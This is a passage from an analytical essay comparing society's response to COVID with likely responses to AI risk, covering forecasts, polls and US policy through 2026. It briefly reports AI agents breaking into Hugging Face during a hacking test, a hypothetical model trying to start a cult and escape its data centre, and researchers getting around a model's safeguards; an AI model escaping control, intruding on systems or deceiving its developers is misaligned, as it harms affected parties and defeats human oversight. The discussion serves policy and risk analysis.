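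Aschenbrenner concedes that the response to COVID was closer to "random flailing" than to a sensible plan, and that it is unclear whether the lockdowns did more good than harm. He expects no better with AGI. But he thinks even a clumsy reaction would probably make it hard to deploy a system that many experts believed could destroy humanity. Developers would then have to solve the alignment problem (making AI reliably do what people intend) to sell their product. If the public overreacted, they would have even more reason to solve it. He also admits that the response might be totally ineffectual.

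This argument is more persuasive than a simple comparison with lockdowns, because blocking a product takes less competence than running a mass testing programme. But it works only if people believe in the danger before deployment, and Krakovna doubted that they would agree in time. It also barely addresses what a company does before it releases a model. If a system can do serious harm while its developers are still training or testing it, blocking its sale would come too late to prevent that harm.

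*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, describes the same forecasting mistake and suggests that forecasters check whether the world they predict makes sense as a whole. For example, it would not make sense for people to keep going to restaurants as normal while the hospitals were full of COVID patients. The post's author had overestimated the difference between countries with and without lockdowns because they didn't foresee how cautious people would choose to be. The author had also failed to foresee how far awareness of AI risk would spread after ChatGPT. Schubert commented that both errors looked like sleepwalk bias.

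The same author also had not expected companies to connect increasingly capable AI systems to the internet for profit. Early writing on AI risk had often discussed instead whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer. People react to AI's usefulness as well as its dangers, so accounting for their reactions may make a forecast gloomier.

In *Crises reveal centralisation*, Schubert argues that governments have more power to respond than they appear to. In normal times they largely leave companies alone, which makes the state look weak. He thinks it is wrong to infer weakness from this, and calls the mistake "extrapolation from normalcy". During the Second World War many governments took control of much of the economy, and during COVID they drastically restricted business and personal freedom. Powerful countries have also limited, though not stopped, the spread of nuclear weapons.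 Schubert thinks governments usually hold back largely because of liberal ideology, but put security first in extreme circumstances. He writes that the US government would act if it saw AI progress at home or abroad as a security threat.

Schubert's examples are good evidence of what governments can do, but weaker evidence of when they will do it. Most governments did not use their power in February 2020, though they had nearly as much then as in March. He himself says that governments may never intervene in AI. AI companies know that the government could step in, so they may try to look less threatening or stay in close touch with officials. They could look less threatening by making their systems safer, or merely by making them seem safer.

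### How much danger a reaction can handle

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* describes how the MNM effect, the strong but short-lived reaction to danger described earlier, might play out in a slow AI takeoff. In its scenario, some warning sign gets slightly worse every day over a couple of years. Safety researchers raise the alarm, but most people ignore them. Nobody learns from smaller disasters, and governments say there is no reason to worry. Then attitudes suddenly change, and countries ban or restrict AI development just before the crisis, or when it is already too late.

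As with COVID, whether such a reaction works depends on how large the danger is. Suppose a frightened society always cuts a virus's transmission by 70%. The table shows what happens over six rounds of infection, starting from 1,000 cases and ignoring immunity.

| R0 | R after the reaction | New cases in the sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.45 | about 8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | about 530 |
| 8 | 2.4 | about 191,000 |

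People react equally strongly in all three cases, but that is enough to stop the virus only when R0 is below about 3.3. At an R0 of 8, they would have to cut transmission by more than 87.5%.

Delay matters most when the reaction is barely strong enough. If the reaction starts two rounds late, cases of a virus with an R0 of 1.5 grow 2.25 times, and about one round at the lower R undoes that growth. With an R0 of 3, cases grow ninefold, and undoing that takes about 21 rounds, or three and a half months at five days each. No comparable number exists for AI. Such a number would have to measure how hard the safety problem is and how fast it is growing, relative to what alarmed governments and companies can do about it. Some harms from AI might also be irreversible, and no later effort could then make up for a delay.

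A strong reaction can also be misdirected. One commenter on the MNM post endorsed the theory that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever policies are already available in prestigious places. If so, obscure policy research done years earlier may determine whether the eventual reaction to AI does any good.

### Self-interest, instinct and algorithms

The commenter who feared that the MNM effect depended on self-interest thought that dependence would also explain why most governments did so little in January and February 2020. In AI development, self-interest can work against restraint. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. A company that stops lowers the risk to everyone, itself included, from 10% to 8%, but it gives up its whole market to four rivals. Its owners may therefore prefer to carry on even if they are frightened.

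A government has more reason to act, because it can restrain all its companies at once. In an interview before the pandemic, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth many trillions of dollars to the United States, even if it cared only about its own 300 million people. One per cent of them is 3 million lives, which comes to $30 trillion at $10 million a life, roughly the typical figure in American safety regulation. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a government that doubts the risk will not make the calculation, and one that believes in it may still think that its restraint would only let another country get ahead.

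The MNM author also worried that people have old instincts about contagion and disgust but none about AI, which has never caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. Aschenbrenner's point about science fiction partly answers this. Another partial answer is that AI's effects will be easy to see. One commenter on Krakovna's post thought they would be as obvious as the effects of cars are to anyone who goes outside. Krakovna replied that people could see what AI was doing to the economy and still not realise that much more powerful systems were coming. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some people would take the risks more seriously, while others would say that their own robot was not trying to take over the world.

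AI also has no equivalent of the daily death counts that kept people cautious in 2020. Figures on AI's capabilities or revenue do not show how close a system is to escaping control, and rising figures can attract investors as easily as they frighten voters.

The objection about algorithms is that restrictions may weaken after people react. If governments limit the computing power used to train a model, developers can still find algorithms that get more out of the same computers, and the limit gives them more reason to look. A commenter on the MNM post expected people to panic only once superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, needed just ten to a hundred times more computing power. If better algorithms tripled what developers could get from the same computing power each year, they would close a tenfold gap in about two years and a hundredfold gap in about four. The commenter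 therefore expected late restrictions to last several years at most, and feared that very persuasive AI systems would weaken the laws even sooner. Improving algorithms are like a rising R0 for a virus. A 70% cut in transmission holds R at 0.9 when R0 is 3, but R rises to 1.05 when R0 reaches 3.5.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and governments could restrict research as well as computing power. A delay of a few years might also help a great deal. Distancing in 2020 was temporary, but it kept many people alive until there were vaccines. A temporary limit on AI could likewise be enough if researchers used the time to find a lasting solution, but it might achieve very little if they did not.

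### Pandemic preparedness since COVID

In a slow takeoff, the first warnings might be incidents separated by quiet periods. It would then matter whether precautions last after the alarm has passed. Pandemic policy had a poor record on this before 2020. Harford (2020) recounts in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* that an international monitoring board warned of "a cycle of panic and neglect" shortly before COVID. SARS and two dangerous influenza epidemics had already given governments a chance to prepare.

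In a later comment, Krakovna wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although some countries, including Canada and the UK, banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home. This gave her some hope that institutions get better with practice, at least when the new warning resembles an earlier one.

International preparation has moved slowly. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that result. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The assembly extended the talks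 in May 2026. In Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026), Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, lamented that the process was dragging on. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

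In September 2026, objections from the United States and a few other countries blocked consensus on a UN declaration on pandemic readiness. Fletcher (2026) reports in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* that the American delegate complained of "divisive ideologies" in the text. Italy objected to terms such as misinformation and suggested that WHO's recent agreements threatened national sovereignty. The declaration still had broad support and could pass by a vote. But the dispute resembles the politicisation that Dai expected for AI, and it came after a pandemic that had killed millions of people in the objecting countries and elsewhere.

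The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the administration reviving biosecurity work years after slashing the departments responsible. It was responding to a new fear that AI could help people carry out biological attacks, so the memory of COVID had evidently not been enough to keep the work going.

Rules on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, have become much stricter. Some people suspect that COVID came from a laboratory, and Krakovna had complained in her later comment that she knew of no significant new initiative to ban such work. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which followed in July, prohibits federal funding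 for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires independent review of borderline projects.

The MNM effect would not lead us to expect such a strong reaction years after the emergency. But the policy's reach is limited. By the policy's own account, stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would require new legislation. It also does not restrict most purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. And microbiologists disagree with the government about whether the ban makes the country safer. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) warns that the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

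## The response to AI since 2023, and whether it would be enough

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn published a story about how the next few decades might go, in which society sleepwalks past several warnings about AI. In one episode, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people. In others, a model tries to start a cult that would free it and then tries to escape from its data centre, and a medical AI hacks a large computer cluster. People are concerned, but the news is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill in the 2010s".

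Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills, and that one spill doesn't normally make them fear a wave of others. He expected a very different reaction to a disaster caused by AI, because AI is a new technology that people understand poorly and that gets much more powerful every year.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett agreed with Schubert and called the mistake "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". By November 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had publicly warned of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless, and Barnett expected rules to become stricter as systems improved.

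Barnett also estimated a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible legal requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its internal weights, or have a second model check its answers for lies. He did not claim that such tests would catch every deception.

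### Attention

Schubert and Barnett were right about attention. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

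At least until the summer, though, few voters treated AI as a priority. In a poll of registered voters from late May and early June, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had also barely changed, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a faster rise in concern. Lack of salience is one of Schubert's five conditions for real sleepwalking, and in early 2026 AI still partly met it.

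An incident that July resembled one of Hobbhahn's episodes. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People did not forget the attack within days. At a panel on such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks" and called for mandatory incident reporting. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Illingworth and Gayr note in their podcast *Slow Takes* that Florida had sued the company in June over other matters, including its safety claims for ChatGPT.

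So far Schubert's reply has held up better than Hobbhahn's story. But the story covers decades, and people may yet get used to such incidents if they become common. The story also somewhat understates the response to oil spills, because courts and regulators can keep dealing with a disaster long after the public has stopped reading about it. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for months, and BP eventually paid tens of billions of dollars.

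### Binding rules

In a comment under his post, Barnett said he was more interested in predicting how strict, good and broad AI rules would be than in predicting what voters would care about most. He thought the rules could be strict even if fewer than 10% of Americans saw AI as the most important issue in 2028.

He posted his forecast as a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In early 2026 the price implied an 82% chance, well inside his range. The figure appears in a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which had just resolved as "no". A "yes" would have required a law or executive order meant to stop companies from publishing dangerous models.

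Forecasters on Metaculus were more doubtful. They gave roughly a one-in-three chance of mandatory federal safety checks by January 2029, according to *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), a question about one of the site's other forecasts. After the government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, traders bet on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026), which can resolve yes only if there is a new federal law or a final, binding agency rule.

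| What would have to happen in the US | Website | Date of estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | August 2025 | 35% |
| Testing requirements for the most advanced models by 2028 | Manifold | Early 2026 | 82% |
| A licence to develop the most advanced models by 2028 | Manifold | Early 2026 | 49% |
| Rules with ways of uncovering AI deception before 2035 | Manifold | Early 2026 | 82% |
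| A binding federal rule for the most capable models in 2026 | Manifold | June 2026 | 35% |

The gap between 35% on Metaculus and 82% on Manifold for similar-sounding events may come partly from the wording, since the Metaculus question specifies a federal mandate, and partly from the months between the estimates. Even so, informed people clearly disagree about how governments will respond. If mandatory checks arrive before 2029, the doubt on Metaculus will look like another case of sleepwalk bias. Otherwise, the traders on Manifold will have overestimated the response.

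It is too early to tell whether Barnett's own forecast is right. If the chance of suitable rules were the same in every year from November 2023 to the end of 2034, a forecast of 60% would imply a 23% chance that the rules existed by December 2026, and a forecast of 90% would imply 47%. If no such rules exist yet, his 60–90% range should drop to about 48–81% for the remaining eight years. It should drop less if, as he thought, governments become more likely to act as AI improves.

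Meanwhile, states have passed laws of their own. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Barnett wrote only of rules "adopted in the United States", so it is unclear whether a state law with good enough tests for deception would count.

### The order against Fable 5

The federal government took its strongest action on AI so far without a new law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off access for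 everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that many weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, the government reacted forcefully to a small problem.

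This is close to the intense but badly run response that Aschenbrenner expected. It also supports Schubert's view that governments have more power over AI companies than their usual restraint suggests, since Washington forced a leading model offline after years of little intervention.

The order is weaker support for Barnett's forecast, because it set no general standard for other companies. The Manifold question about binding rules explicitly excludes the order. The order was also a reaction to misuse by people, whereas Barnett's forecast is about models that deceive their developers. Preparing for one of these dangers may do little to protect against the other.

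### Rules that last

Barnett had cited Biden's executive order as a clear sign that society was taking AI seriously, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Soon afterwards, the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that he would probably restore some of it, which was a good forecast. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, and Anthropic has since promised government experts early access to its most capable models for testing. But the common standard Anthropic describes is voluntary, and the company wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

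Trump remains opposed to going much further. In November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, though he also said AI's bad elements needed careful management. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law.

Companies have sometimes held back voluntarily. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This was a setback for a company racing its competitors, and a forecaster who expected developers to ignore safety entirely would not have predicted it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

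Events therefore fit the MNM effect better than Barnett's picture of rules that grow steadily stricter. The order against Fable 5 was sudden and strong but lasted only 18 days. Biden's order lasted about 15 months and ended because the president changed, which had little to do with whether the danger had faded. Rules that depend on one president's signature are easy to reverse, so anyone who forecasts that a rule will be adopted before 2035 also needs to forecast whether it will still be in force when the dangerous systems arrive.

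### Bensinger's ten reasons

Even a lasting response might be too weak. Schubert raised this question in April 2023 with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. Bensinger had published ten reasons why he expected "AGI ruin", in which AGI destroys humanity's future. Schubert pointed out that nine were about AI systems and only one, which Bensinger discussed in less detail, was about how society would respond. Schubert thought the list worked better as a warning than as a prediction.

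Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, felt that MIRI's case was "almost more about sociology than computer science". To him, it seemed to assume that people would react too late, refuse to give up the benefits of AI and fail to coordinate, and that the government would be feckless. He said the argument struck people as overconfident because few of them believe that sociology can predict such things.

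Bensinger replied in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). He said he had put the technical reasons first because nobody can call a response inadequate without knowing what the problem requires. For example, people who think alignment is easy will not worry that few researchers work on it. He also thought he needed only weak claims about society, such as that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would.

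That claim is indeed weak if many companies have the system. With invented numbers, if 50 companies each have a 5% chance of using it recklessly, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With five companies, it is only 23%. Governments can influence how many companies have such systems, and a law or a shared scare could restrain all of them at once, making their decisions no longer independent. This supports Moskovitz's further point that the problem of deploying AGI safely is itself part of society's response. Bensinger accepted that social claims matter here, but still thought the strong claims in his argument were about the technology.

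### Whether uncertainty about society lowers the risk

Schubert then offered a simple argument that he thought many people would make. Whether AI leads to doom depends on how society responds, which is uncertain. So it is uncertain whether AI leads to doom, and the probability of doom isn't very high.

Bensinger agreed that the response was uncertain and called this one of his largest reasons for hope. But he did not think the uncertainty helped much, because an adequate response would have to be very large and very unlike anything civilisation had done before. One can be unsure whether governments will panic, ban some systems or do nothing, and still be fairly sure that they won't do something extraordinarily difficult.

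The disagreement is easier to see if we separate the probability of a strong response from the probability that a strong response would be adequate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of doom is 95% without an adequate response and 5% with one, and that only a strong response can be adequate.

| Chance of a strong response | Chance that a strong response is adequate | Risk of doom |
|---|---|---|
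| 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 90% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 87% |

A forecaster who corrects for sleepwalk bias might raise the chance of a strong response from 50% to 90%. This cuts the risk by 29 percentage points if strong responses usually work, but by only about 4 if they rarely do. Schubert's first premise, that doom depends on the response, is true in all four rows, but a strong response reduces the risk much less when the problem is very hard.

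COVID is evidence about the first column, and a little about the second, because it showed how badly governments can carry out a response. But whether a strong response to AI would be adequate depends mainly on how hard alignment is, which data on lockdowns can't settle. Bensinger's confidence therefore has to come from his technical arguments. If those are wrong, his reply to Schubert fails too, even if he understands politics well.

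Schubert's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Uncertainty rules out probabilities close to 0% and 100%, but it is compatible with 59% or even 87%, which most people would call very high. Schubert allowed for this when he said that the tension between uncertainty about society and confidence in doom depended on the degree of each. To get a low probability, he would need to argue that an adequate response is likely, which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody knows what the response will be.

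### What counts as an unlikely response

Bensinger's view that an adequate response is unlikely rests partly on how many things would have to go right. If a response required five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But the steps may not be independent, because a government frightened enough to limit the training of new models might also be frightened enough to inspect data centres and negotiate with rivals. If one change of mood produced all five steps, the chance could be close to 50%. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities as if the steps were unrelated can make a mistake similar to sleepwalk bias, because they overlook how a single shock changes many people's behaviour together.

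Bensinger also quotes an earlier conversation between the researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky said he had no specific forecast of what governments would do about AI. He was only sceptical when others imagined elaborately beneficial reactions from "some alternate nicer political universe" that had responded to COVID completely differently. He also doubted that the United States and China would cooperate deeply on AI before it caused a disaster, because that sounded like something that had never happened.

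COVID supports the first part of this. It is hard to imagine the governments that wasted their warning in early 2020 carrying out a subtle plan for AI years in advance. But "it has never happened" is a poor guide in an emergency. In January 2020 it would have been an equally good reason to doubt that governments around the world would soon order billions of people to stay at home. Those orders were unprecedented but crude, so the pandemic is more encouraging for someone who thinks a crude measure, such as a ban on training larger models, would be enough.

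Bensinger doesn't think the response would be enough. He wrote that a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or even twenty, which he would find amazing, but that he would still very much expect catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035. He also thought a panic could make things worse in some cases.

How much twenty extra years would help depends on how fast researchers make progress. If they had a 3% chance of solving alignment in each extra year, five years would give them a 14% chance and twenty years a 46% chance. If the yearly chance were 0.3%, twenty years would give them only 6%. In 2020 scientists already knew a good deal about making vaccines, and they had the first ones ready within a year. Nobody has a comparable record in aligning superintelligence that could be used to estimate the yearly chance.
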